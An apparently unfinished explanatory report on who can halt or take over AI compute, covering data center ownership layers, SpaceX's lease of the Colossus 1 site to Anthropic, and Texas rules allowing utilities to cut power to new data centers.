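# Veto power and commandeering power over AI compute

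## Who can stop AI compute and who can take it over

AI compute is the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, together with the buildings, electricity and networks that keep those chips working. Veto power over compute is the ability to halt or withhold it without being able to use it oneself. An electricity company exercises this power by cutting the supply to a data center, which stops the machines but doesn't help the company obtain an AI model. Commandeering power is the ability to redirect compute, or a model running on it, to one's own purposes, or to copy what runs on it. A cloud company exercises this power when it reassigns a customer's machines to its own work.

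The distinction between veto power and commandeering power matters to a dispute about concentration. A few companies run the most capable AI systems, which raises the questions of who could stop them if they misused that position and who could seize it from them. People usually assume that many parties could stop them and very few could seize their position. That is about right for a data center split among many independent owners. How far it holds elsewhere depends on who owns what and whether the owners answer to the same people.

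### The layers of a data center

The land, buildings and chips at the Abilene, Texas, site have different owners, and OpenAI, the company most people associate with the site, owns neither the buildings nor the chips. Abilene is the flagship of Stargate, the data center programme that OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank lead. The research organisation Epoch AI put its capacity in July 2026 at 824 megawatts, with computing power equal to about one million H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick). Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, leases the land from the developer Lancium, according to the property news outlet Bisnow. Lancium's role is limited to finding the land and providing the power infrastructure, according to *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025), which draws on an interview with the company's chief executive. Crusoe built eight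 data center buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, and the local utility is AEP Texas, according to the industry database Baxtel. Oracle owns the chips. It committed about $40 billion to buying them from Nvidia, TechSpot reported, and JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion towards the construction.

Most large AI sites have the same layers, even where fewer companies hold them.

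The land and the building usually belong to a property developer, an investment fund or a specialised data center landlord. A landlord's power usually comes from the lease. The landlord can evict a tenant, but normally only with a court order, and the machines can keep running while the case goes on. The landlord's lenders also have claims on the property.

Data centers get power from a utility over the grid, from on-site generators, or from both. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a mix of on-site natural gas and grid power at Abilene. Cooling is now as strict a requirement as power. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey by an engineer at the network-equipment maker Ciena writing in a personal capacity, puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. Clusters of AI chips now commonly exceed that limit and need liquid cooling, so a site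 with all the chips it needs may still have to wait for a water permit.

The operator (the company that runs the machines day to day) generally controls the network inside the data center, where switches and cables connect thousands of chips so that they work as a single machine. Telecoms carriers own or lease the fiber that connects the site to everyone else. If a carrier cuts those lines, a model can no longer serve the public from that building, although a training job whose data is already on site might keep running for a while.

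The next layer is the chips and their firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that US firms design most of the advanced chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. The designer, the manufacturer and the eventual owner each have a different kind of control. A designer that stops selling deprives new data centres of its chips, but chips already installed keep working unless the designer can also disable them remotely. Ownership varies even within one programme. Based on 2025 announcements, Epoch AI expects SoftBank to own the hardware at two Stargate sites and Oracle to own it at the rest, with all the sites doing OpenAI's work.

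The control plane is the administrative software, one layer above the chips, through which a cloud provider starts, stops, moves and assigns machines. Whoever runs it can act on a single customer, which companies at lower layers cannot easily do. Creative Strategies' *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* illustrates the difference with two companies. Core Scientific owns land, power and cooling, and its customer brings the hardware. CoreWeave owns the chips, builds the software and manages the layer that assigns work to them. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* claims that nine of the ten leading model providers rely on its cloud. The report is written for shareholders, and "rely on" could mean for a tenth of a provider's needs or for most of them. Even so, the claim suggests that firms which compete fiercely over models may depend on the same cloud provider.

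The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. The AI developer normally holds the weights. In most of these arrangements, the developer is also the tenant, the company that runs its workloads on machines or in a building that someone else provides.

Diagrams of the layers of AI compute leave out staff. The operator employs the technicians who replace failed parts and keep the cooling loops running, and the tenant employs the engineers who know how its software works. Neither group owns anything in the building, but without them the chips and the model would soon be of little use.

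Companies combine these layers very differently. The newsletter Measured AI's *Neoclouds* ranks six specialist cloud companies by how much of their physical plant they own. Crusoe, which builds from the power supply up, ranks highest, and Fluidstack, which it treats as a pure tenant-operator, ranks lowest. The less a company owns, the more it needs outside credit, such as rent guarantees from chipmakers and lease backstops from big cloud companies. These guarantors may end up with a say over machines they neither house nor run.

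### Halting, repossessing, redirecting, copying

Four acts are open to a party that wants to interfere with compute, and they leave it with very different things in hand.

A utility can halt the machines with a breaker, a cloud provider by suspending an account, and an attacker with explosives. A halt can be blunt, stopping the whole site, or selective, cutting off one customer, model or use and leaving the rest alone. A utility can only halt bluntly, since the power for every tenant comes down the same lines. The harm depends on the work the halt interrupts. Cruzes rates training as hard to move, because its chips must stay closely synchronized, and inference, the running of a finished model for users, as somewhat easier. A developer with copies of its model running in several places can lose one of them and keep serving customers. A halt does more harm to a developer that is halfway through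 training at its only large site.

Repossessing means taking back hardware for other work without obtaining the model or data that ran on it. Whether it counts as commandeering depends on who does it. A bank that seizes chips after a default halts the work running on them, but has no use for the chips except to sell them. An AI company that takes back chips it had rented to a rival gains computing power, because it can run its own models on them after some engineering work. The owner of the Colossus 1 data center has this second kind of right under its lease.

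Redirecting means using a cluster or a running model for one's own purposes. To redirect a cluster, an actor needs enough control over the scheduling software to run its own jobs on the machines, but it does not need access to the tenant's model. To redirect a model, the actor must send the model its own requests or change the model's instructions, which requires the tenant's cooperation, the tenant's credentials or deep control of the machine. It does not need to read the model's weights.

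Copying takes the weights or the data but leaves the original in place. It is the only one of the four acts that nobody can reverse. Power can be restored, leases can be renegotiated, and engineers can remove an intruder from a cluster, but a developer cannot recall a file that someone else has stored. Copying does not transfer any compute, so whoever copies a large model still needs their own chips to run it.

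Redirecting and copying count as commandeering, as does repossession by a party that can use the chips, but halting does not. The table shows which acts each party can normally perform alone. The entries depend on what each party holds, and a contract can change any of them.

| Party | Halt | Repossess the chips | Redirect machines or model | Copy weights or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Yes, usually by eviction | Only if it also owns the chips | No | No |
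| Utility or water supplier | Yes, for the whole site | No | No | No |
| Network carrier | Yes, for outside users | No | No | Only unencrypted traffic |
| Chip designer | New supply only, unless it can disable chips remotely | No | Not without tampering with firmware | Not without tampering with firmware |
| Chip owner | Yes | Yes | Only with the control plane | Only with the keys |
| Cloud provider running the control plane | Yes, one customer at a time | Yes, if it owns the chips | Machines yes; the model if its protections fail | If it holds the keys or can read memory |
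| AI developer | Its own work only | No | Its own model | Already has them |
| Government | By order to any of the above | By seizure | By compelling the provider or developer | By compelling the provider or developer |

The power in the first four rows is almost entirely veto power. Owning the chips gives some power to commandeer them, and running the control plane gives substantial power to do so. The last row is hard to classify because a government with enough legal authority can use anyone else's power.

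### Why stopping is easier than taking over

A data center needs all of its inputs at the same time, including power, cooling and a network connection. Cruzes extends this point to whole regions, where hardware that has already arrived is unusable if power or cooling is missing. Engineers call this a series system, meaning that the failure of any one part stops the whole. A party that controls a single input, such as an electric utility, can therefore halt a data center without any particular skill or knowledge of language models.

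Taking over AI compute, unlike stopping it, requires four things at once. To run another company's model on that company's machines, an actor needs lasting access to the machines, which usually means possessing them, and administrative credentials to control them. It also needs the decryption keys, because a developer can encrypt its stored weights so that no one unauthorised can read them. S&P Global treats key management as crucial to who controls data for this reason. Finally, the actor needs staff who can keep thousands of chips working together.

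Some invented numbers make the gap visible. They are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose a site depends on six suppliers, and each has an independent 5% chance of halting it in a given year. The site gets through the year only if all six hold off, and the chance of that is 0.95 multiplied by itself six times, or about 74%. So

chance of at least one halt = 1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%.

Now suppose that a takeover needs three separate conditions (possession, credentials and keys, leaving staff aside as something money can buy) and that a hostile party has an independent 5% chance of obtaining each one in the year. It needs all three, so

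chance of a takeover = 0.05^3 = 0.0125%,

or one year in 8,000. The halt is about 2,100 times as likely as the takeover, although every number that went into the sum was the same 5%. The whole difference comes from "any one of six" against "all three together". More suppliers push the halt risk up, and more conditions push the takeover risk down.

How much should anyone trust this? The direction is sound where the assumptions hold, but they are easy to break.

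If the site has a second, independent power source that can carry the full load, it loses power only when both sources halt, so the halt risk from that input drops from 5% to 0.05^2, or 0.25%. The total risk falls only from about 26% to about 23%, because the other five inputs still have a single supplier each. With a backup for all six, it falls to about 1.5%. So a site is exposed to many vetoes only if substitutes for its inputs are scarce. The gas generators at Abilene remove the utility's veto only if they can run the site on their own and whatever stops the grid power doesn't also stop the gas.

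The takeover calculation is further off. A cloud company that owns the chips, runs the control plane and looks after its customer's encryption keys already meets all three conditions, so there are no separate probabilities to multiply. The takeover risk is then the chance that the company, or somebody with authority over it, decides to use that power. If that chance is 5%, the risk is 5%, four hundred times the figure above. With two such parties, either of which could act, the risk is 1 − 0.95^2, or nearly 10%. Takeover risk then rises with each additional holder, as halt risk does.

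Some takeovers also need fewer than three conditions. An intruder with stolen credentials can run jobs on a cluster without possessing the building or decrypting anything. Copying weights takes credentials and perhaps keys, and can be done from another continent. Encryption protects stored weights well, but the machine ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to prevent this by keeping data and models unreadable even to the machine's operator.

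The most important assumption is that the decisions are independent. If all six suppliers would act only on the same government's order, and that order had a 5% chance of arriving, the halt risk would be 5% rather than 26%, because the site would face one decision with six ways of carrying it out. If one order, also with a 5% chance, could deliver possession, credentials and keys together, the takeover risk would be 5% too, and the halt risk would no longer be 2,100 times as large. The number of companies around a data center is therefore of little use in estimating these risks unless one also knows how many separate decisions they represent.

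Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined veto players as the individual or collective actors who must agree before the status quo can change, and argued that the potential for policy change falls as their number rises. In a data center, the status quo is that the machines are running, so a supplier's veto would end the status quo, whereas a legislator's would preserve it. This difference matters to whether many vetoes restrain a concentrated power.

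### Chokepoints and panopticons

The main theory of how someone turns a position in a network into power over others predates the AI building boom. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) set out to explain how the United States could punish foreign companies that had no presence on its soil. They argued that economic networks tend to grow hubs, whereas many scholars had expected globalisation to spread power by making everybody depend on everybody else. Hubs grow because new members link to whoever already has the most links and a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. Once the pattern has set, any single user would lose by leaving.

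Farrell and Newman's best example is SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. In 1977 it connected about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Nobody designed it as an instrument of state power, but a state with authority over such a hub can use it as one. The state can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or read what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else.

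To exploit a hub, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions with the power to give its owners orders. A state may therefore be able to collect information from a hub without being able to cut other states off from it. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both as long as they agreed, since SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information without asking its allies, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that those companies cut other states out of the network.

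The theory also applies fairly easily to companies. The definition in Drezner (2020), *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, covers any "actor" that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which would include a landlord or a utility.

The chokepoint effect is the same as veto power. The panopticon effect differs from commandeering power because it lets an actor observe a resource but not redirect it. A government that reads SWIFT messages learns who is paying whom, but reading them does not let it spend the money. The same is true of a cloud provider running a customer's AI work. CSIS's *An Overview of Global Cloud Competition* notes that even when the data is encrypted, the pattern of use is visible and may be valuable to an intelligence service. A provider might infer from it that a customer had begun a very large training run, but this would not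 give the provider the model.

A model is itself information, so anyone monitoring compute who can record the complete weights in readable form obtains a copy of the model. The important distinction is between observing how somebody uses an asset and obtaining the asset. Farrell and Newman had little need to draw it for payment messages, because an interceptor can't put a bank message to work as they could a copied model.

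Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, apply the framework to cloud data centers. By their account, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly 70% of the world market for on-demand cloud infrastructure, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent control much of the rest. US law can give the authorities access to data that American companies hold anywhere in the world, and Chinese intelligence law probably has a comparable effect. Either government could also bar sanctioned customers from its companies' cloud services. To illustrate the effects of losing access, they cite a brief, accidental fault at one Amazon data center in Virginia that froze banking apps, warehouses, security cameras and robot vacuum cleaners one morning in December 2021.

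The political scientist Lars Gjesvik has observed a shift in who holds power over undersea cables. Older cables had many owners and converged on a few landing points, so power lay with the states that governed those places. Newer cables land in many places and belong to a few giant cloud companies. The hub is now the company, and the state with leverage is the one where the company has its headquarters.

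A country can therefore have the machines on its soil without controlling them. Richardson, Yi and colleagues tried to measure this in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), using a dataset of 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the researchers used as a rough proxy for computing power. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of investment value was 56%. The true shares could be quite different, because the data come from public announcements and the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects.

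Such an operator gives Washington a legal claim, which Richardson and colleagues distinguish from control. Several governments may claim the same building: the one where it stands, the one where its operator has its headquarters and the one whose citizens' data it holds. A government's ability to compel access to the data or restrict the use of the chips depends on its power to enforce, existing agreements between the states and the company's cooperation. A government needs much less cooperation to stop the machines than to use them.

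## Colossus 1: a landlord that can take back its chips

At Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, the landlord and the tenant compete to build leading AI models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, controls the site. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models. The tenant since May 2026 is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. At Abilene, the companies that own the building and the chips do not compete with their tenant, OpenAI, to build such models.

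SpaceX and Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May. Anthropic took the whole site, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). These include H100s, H200s and GB200s, according to *SpaceX to give Anthropic access to Colossus AI data center* (Çakmak, 2026).

Anthropic badly needed the machines. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of eighty times. Musk's company had spare capacity. It had built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train Grok, then moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* cites a report that the company was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though either weak demand or inefficient use could explain such a low figure. Anthropic soon rented capacity at Colossus 2 as well.

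### Musk's condition

Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, reprinted the post and called the condition a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

The press release did not include the condition. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that it was unclear whether the contract included it. Hajdari, in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'*, found no confirmation and no stated threshold for harm.

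The contract would settle the question, but SpaceX did not publish it. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and must attach any contract on which its business substantially depends. In late May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered attaching the Anthropic agreements. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, quotes the company's reply of 1 June. SpaceX argued that it did not depend on Anthropic, because it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It added that either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences".

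That reply is better evidence of SpaceX's power than Musk's post is. SpaceX sent it to a regulator through its lawyers, and it describes a right to take the chips back that does not depend on harm to humanity.

### How long the lease lasts

According to SpaceX's S-1, made public on 20 May, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its headline figure on those terms. A week later, Musk described a 180-day commitment with a 90-day cancellation right for both sides. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back, and that SpaceX would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* calculated that, on Musk's account, the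 deal was worth at most $7.5 billion unless the parties extended it.

The two accounts were compatible. SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, added that neither party could give notice during the first three months. With the 90-day notice period, the lease would therefore last at least about 180 days. Musk had described this minimum, while the S-1 described the maximum term.

The companies then agreed to wait longer before either could leave the deal. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October, after several amendments to the deal, and the terms in it differ from those SpaceX disclosed earlier. The notice period, though, is 90 days in all three filings.

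| Filing | Monthly payment | Earliest date for giving notice | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's S-1, May 2026 | $1.25 billion | No initial period mentioned | May 2029 |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | After three months, so about August 2026 | May 2029 |
| Anthropic's S-1, October 2026 | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | During 2029 |

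Anthropic put the most it could spend at $120.5 billion, but it has committed to far less. The fixed periods end in January and March. Depending on the exact days, one agreement could finish in April 2027 and the other between the end of May and the end of June. Even paying the full rate from December until the end of June would cost Anthropic about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the maximum.

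Given these dates, Musk's condition might add little. Once the fixed periods are over, SpaceX can end the lease without giving a reason, so a right to reclaim the compute because of harm would matter only if it let SpaceX act before then or in less than 90 days.

Neither side seems to have used its exit so far. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reported no known cancellation notice as of mid-November. A few days earlier, an unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts had circulated on X, claiming that Anthropic did not plan to extend the lease beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the compute back, but that he expected the opposite. On 18 November he told a conference that Anthropic was extremely likely to keep renting and would most probably want another 10 gigawatts. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish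 New Data Centres* notes that Anthropic has announced no such deal. Musk also has an obvious interest in investors believing that demand for his data centers will grow.

### What SpaceX could do to its tenant

SpaceX can halt Anthropic's work at Colossus 1 because it controls the building and the power supply, including gas turbines on the site. Cutting the power before the contract's fixed periods end would presumably be a breach, but the machines would still stop running.

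Losing access to Colossus 1 would harm people using Claude much more than the development of new models. Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, wrote that the company would use Colossus for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Anthropic used the extra capacity to raise customers' usage limits, so the first sign of a halt would probably be lower limits.

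SpaceX can also repossess the chips. If it gave 90 days' notice, it would not get a copy of Claude, because Anthropic could move its users to other sites, delete its files and hand back empty machines. A sudden seizure would be more dangerous, because copies of the model might still be on the site. Cutting the power would erase the chips' working memory but not the stored files, and only encryption would keep SpaceX from reading those.

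It is harder to say whether SpaceX could redirect or copy Claude. The passages about the deal in the two companies' S-1 filings cover the price, the type of capacity and the notice period, but not who administers the servers or holds the encryption keys. SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements" in the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces. The name suggests that SpaceX does more than rent out a building, but it fits two quite different arrangements.

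In one arrangement, SpaceX maintains the hardware, and Anthropic installs its own operating system and the software that assigns work to the chips. SpaceX's staff would have to tamper with the machines to reach Claude. In the other, SpaceX also runs the control plane. It could run its own jobs on some of the chips Anthropic was paying for, as customers of cryptocurrency-mining hosts have accused their hosts of doing. To reach Claude, SpaceX would still need Anthropic's credentials or a way around Anthropic's protections.

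When Anthropic serves users from Memphis, Claude's decrypted weights are normally on machines in SpaceX's building. The H100 and its successors support confidential computing, but this protects the weights only if Anthropic has turned it on and it withstands an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

The law also gives Anthropic some protection. SpaceX has a contractual right to take back its chips, but copying Anthropic's models would expose SpaceX to a lawsuit and possibly to criminal charges. The filings show that SpaceX can stop Anthropic from using the chips and repossess them, but not what else it could do.

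### A landlord with a use for the machines

If SpaceX evicted an AI company from Colossus 1, it would get a working AI cluster, and it already has models to run there. An ordinary data center landlord that evicts an AI company gets an empty building and has to find a new tenant.

When an AI developer takes back compute it was renting to a rival, the balance between them shifts twice as far as if the same amount had been shut off, because the landlord can use the compute itself. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 megawatts of compute. If a utility cuts off 300 megawatts of the second developer's supply, the first leads by 300 megawatts. If the second was instead renting those 300 megawatts from the first, which takes them back for its own models, the first has 1,300 megawatts and the second has 700, so the lead is 600.

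SpaceX also has different incentives from a utility. A utility would gain nothing by deciding that Claude is harmful, and would lose a customer if it acted on that decision. SpaceX competes with Anthropic, and could take back the chips Anthropic uses if it decided Claude was harmful. The competition has widened since the deal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that SpaceX had agreed to buy the maker of Cursor, an AI coding tool, for $60 billion, and Anthropic also sells a coding tool.

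Musk's condition might still be a useful check on a powerful AI company if Anthropic's models did something terrible and nobody else acted. SpaceX could quickly shut down part of Anthropic's capacity without waiting for a court. But the compute would pass from one leading developer to another, so checking Anthropic would also benefit xAI. A veto held by someone with no use for the chips would not have this side effect.

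Few people inside SpaceX could overrule Musk's decision. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two main classes of shares, one of which carries ten votes per share and elects a majority of the board. Musk holds enough of that class to control the company. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed in May, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and attributed the remaining doubt to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

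### What taking the chips back would cost

If SpaceX replaced Claude with Grok on all the chips that Anthropic rents, the most immediate cost would be the lost rent. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. Anthropic expects its full payments to be $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. In May, an analyst estimated Grok's revenue at less than $1 billion a year.

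SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers. It had a reason to say so, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic, but the shortage of AI compute makes the claim plausible. If the claim is right, the prospect of losing rent does little to protect Anthropic from eviction. Demand from other customers would also make it more likely that the next user of the chips would be another tenant and not xAI.

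SpaceX might use its exit right to charge Anthropic more instead of taking back the chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic e SpaceX*, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could give Anthropic 90 days' notice and then double or triple the price. Anthropic would keep running Claude in Memphis. This seems likelier than SpaceX taking the chips for Grok, because SpaceX would keep its income and would not have to adapt the site to its own work.

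SpaceX could find it difficult to adapt Colossus 1 for its own use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Those problems matter most for a training run spread over several sites. They would matter less if SpaceX used Colossus 1 by itself to serve Grok, though Grok would need many more users to use its full capacity.

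SpaceX is also building quickly, which weakens its reason to reclaim an older site. It had 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of September, and Musk said in October that he would be surprised by less than 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Colossus 1 would be about 2% of that. But Musk's forecasts are often optimistic, and if construction falls behind, SpaceX would have more reason to take back the chips already running in Memphis.

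If SpaceX cut Anthropic off during the fixed periods, Anthropic could presumably sue for damages, unless the contract does contain a harm condition that covers the case. After those periods, SpaceX can end the agreements without penalty by giving notice, if its description to the SEC still applies to the amended versions.

SpaceX's reputation with other tenants may restrain it for longer. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for compute and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). In November, Udinmwen (2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*) reported that Anthropic and Google together supplied more than half of SpaceX's revenue and that Musk had sidelined some of the company's own AI projects. If SpaceX seized Anthropic's machines on a pretext, Google would have good reason to leave, and new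 customers would ask for contracts that SpaceX could not cancel so easily. Customers would be much less alarmed if SpaceX gave Anthropic the agreed notice, since their own contracts allow the same thing.

### The tenant's other suppliers

Anthropic's main defence is to run Claude in many places. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the commitments in a draft of Anthropic's S-1: $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's cloud, $31 billion to Microsoft and up to $86 billion to two smaller providers, in addition to chip purchases. Infobae reports that the contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, except after an uncorrected serious breach. If SpaceX shut off its machines, Claude would lose some capacity but keep running elsewhere.

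But the loss would be large. Anthropic expects to pay about $46 billion under its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A full year of payments to SpaceX would be about $37 billion. Anthropic pays more for compute that it buys at short notice, so SpaceX's share of its capacity is probably smaller than these figures suggest. That share is still too large to replace in 90 days unless other providers have spare chips, and they are least likely to have them during a shortage that would make SpaceX want its own chips back.

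Timing makes this worse. Anthropic has another $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that can be terminated, but it expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Both SpaceX agreements could have ended several months earlier.

Even with several suppliers, Anthropic still relies on rivals. It acknowledges in its prospectus that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are its competitors as well as its investors and customers. Google develops the Gemini models, so it too could find a use for chips that it took back from Anthropic, but it has signed contracts that make this much harder than it is for SpaceX. Anthropic's protection comes partly from having several suppliers and partly from contract terms that it did not get from SpaceX.

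The company has started to change the arrangement. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and houses them in dedicated data centers that others operate for it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. This separates the contract for the chips from the contract for the building. The building's owner could still shut Claude down there, but would have no right to keep the chips and run its own models on them.

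## Texas: cutting power to large data centers

An electric utility can shut down a data center but, unlike SpaceX at Colossus 1, it has no use for the chips inside. In 2025, Texas passed a law that allows new data centers to be disconnected from the grid. In 2026, its governor also used the state's control over grid connections to delay data centers that had not yet been built.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that serves most of the state and decides when demand has to fall. Local utilities own the wires and disconnect customers. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC), whose members the governor appoints, writes the rules for both.

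Companies have asked ERCOT to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). That is more than five times the grid's record peak. Much of the requested demand will probably never materialize, as the PUC's chairman has acknowledged (quoted in Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, 2026).

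### What Senate Bill 6 allows

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, provides three ways to reduce a large customer's electricity demand in an emergency.

| | Forced cut | Order to use backup power or reduce demand | Paid reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Those connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, except critical industrial and gas facilities | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts whose backup can carry at least half their demand | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 megawatts |
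| Emergency | Firm load shed, when the grid can't meet demand and utilities must cut customers off | A shortage that remains after ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | An emergency that ERCOT expects |
| Who acts | The utility, during a load shed | ERCOT directs the utility, which instructs the customer | ERCOT calls on customers it has contracted |
| Notice | No minimum, though the utility must confer with the customer where feasible | "Reasonable notice" | At least 24 hours |

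Whether the forced cut applies to a data center depends on when it joined the transmission grid, not on the 75-megawatt threshold. A 30-megawatt data center that joined in January 2026 is subject to the cut, while a 300-megawatt one that joined in November 2025 is not. The threshold determines which new or expanded sites must meet the state's connection standards. Those sites must pay at least $100,000 for a first study, show that they control their land and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that might replace the project.

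Before a utility connects a transmission-voltage customer, it must have a protocol for cutting off that customer's power, and any equipment the protocol requires must be in place. A breaker that the utility can open remotely would meet the requirement, though the law doesn't specify a device.

All three powers depend on a shortage of electricity. A utility would need some other legal authority to cut off a data center because of what its AI was doing. But once the equipment is in place, legislators could widen the grounds for using it.

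Texas may soon use the forced cut. ERCOT's chief operating officer told state senators that rolling blackouts could reach West Texas as early as 2027 because of overloaded transmission lines, according to HPPR's *Despite protest, regulators clear path for bigger transmission lines across Texas* (2026).

### The rules so far

The PUC has until the end of 2026 to put the law into effect. POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that the PUC had completed two of the five sets of rules by March. One covers the information a utility must supply before ERCOT includes a proposed data center in its forecasts. The other requires the PUC's approval before a large new customer can draw its power directly from an existing power plant.

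The commission adopted the main connection standards on 18 September, after softening its draft. The commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects longer to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The paid reduction service was still a proposal at the end of July, with comments due in early September. The fifth set of rules, on how customers share the cost of transmission lines, is due in December.

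ERCOT still exercises its power over individual data centers mainly through the utilities. In July, Abbott recommended that legislators clarify the PUC's authority to impose reliability requirements on large computing customers, including direct instructions from ERCOT to cut demand.

The PUC has also had to protect the grid from data centers that disconnect themselves. In July it approved "ride-through" rules (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). Such rules require large customers to stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage or frequency, because suddenly losing a very large load can make a disturbance worse. For the same reason, a utility would usually prefer to reduce a large site's demand in stages.

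Other grid operators have less freedom to choose who loses power first. PJM, which serves Chicago and much of the Midwest and East Coast, wanted to cut off large new users before other customers if the new users had not lined up extra power. Federal regulators rejected that part of its plan in October and left the choice to the states, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

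### What a power cut does to an AI company

A utility can cut power to a data center without knowing what is running inside, so a tenant can't evade a cut by hiding its activity. The equipment that Senate Bill 6 requires lets the utility disconnect a data center while leaving a nearby hospital connected, but the utility can't use it to shut down only one of the models running in the building.

A data center's operator knows immediately when a utility cuts its grid supply, but may take months to discover that somebody has copied a model. The utility therefore can't cut the supply secretly, and will have to explain the cut to the customer and probably to a regulator and a court. The utility gains only electricity for other customers, which is the purpose of a cut during a shortage.

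Cutting grid power may not stop the computers, because large data centers usually have batteries for the first moments of an outage and generators for longer ones. Senate Bill 6 allows ERCOT to require a site with enough backup to either start its generators or reduce its demand. If the generators can carry the full load, the AI work continues. But the law does not exempt the owner from pollution limits, so a site with diesel backup may be unable to run on it for long.

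Short power cuts also cost little by the industry's standards. *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month in revenue. That is about $270,000 an hour, so a four-hour cut would cost the site roughly $1.1 million in sales. A training run would also lose the work done since its last saved copy.

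### Abbott's pause on new connections

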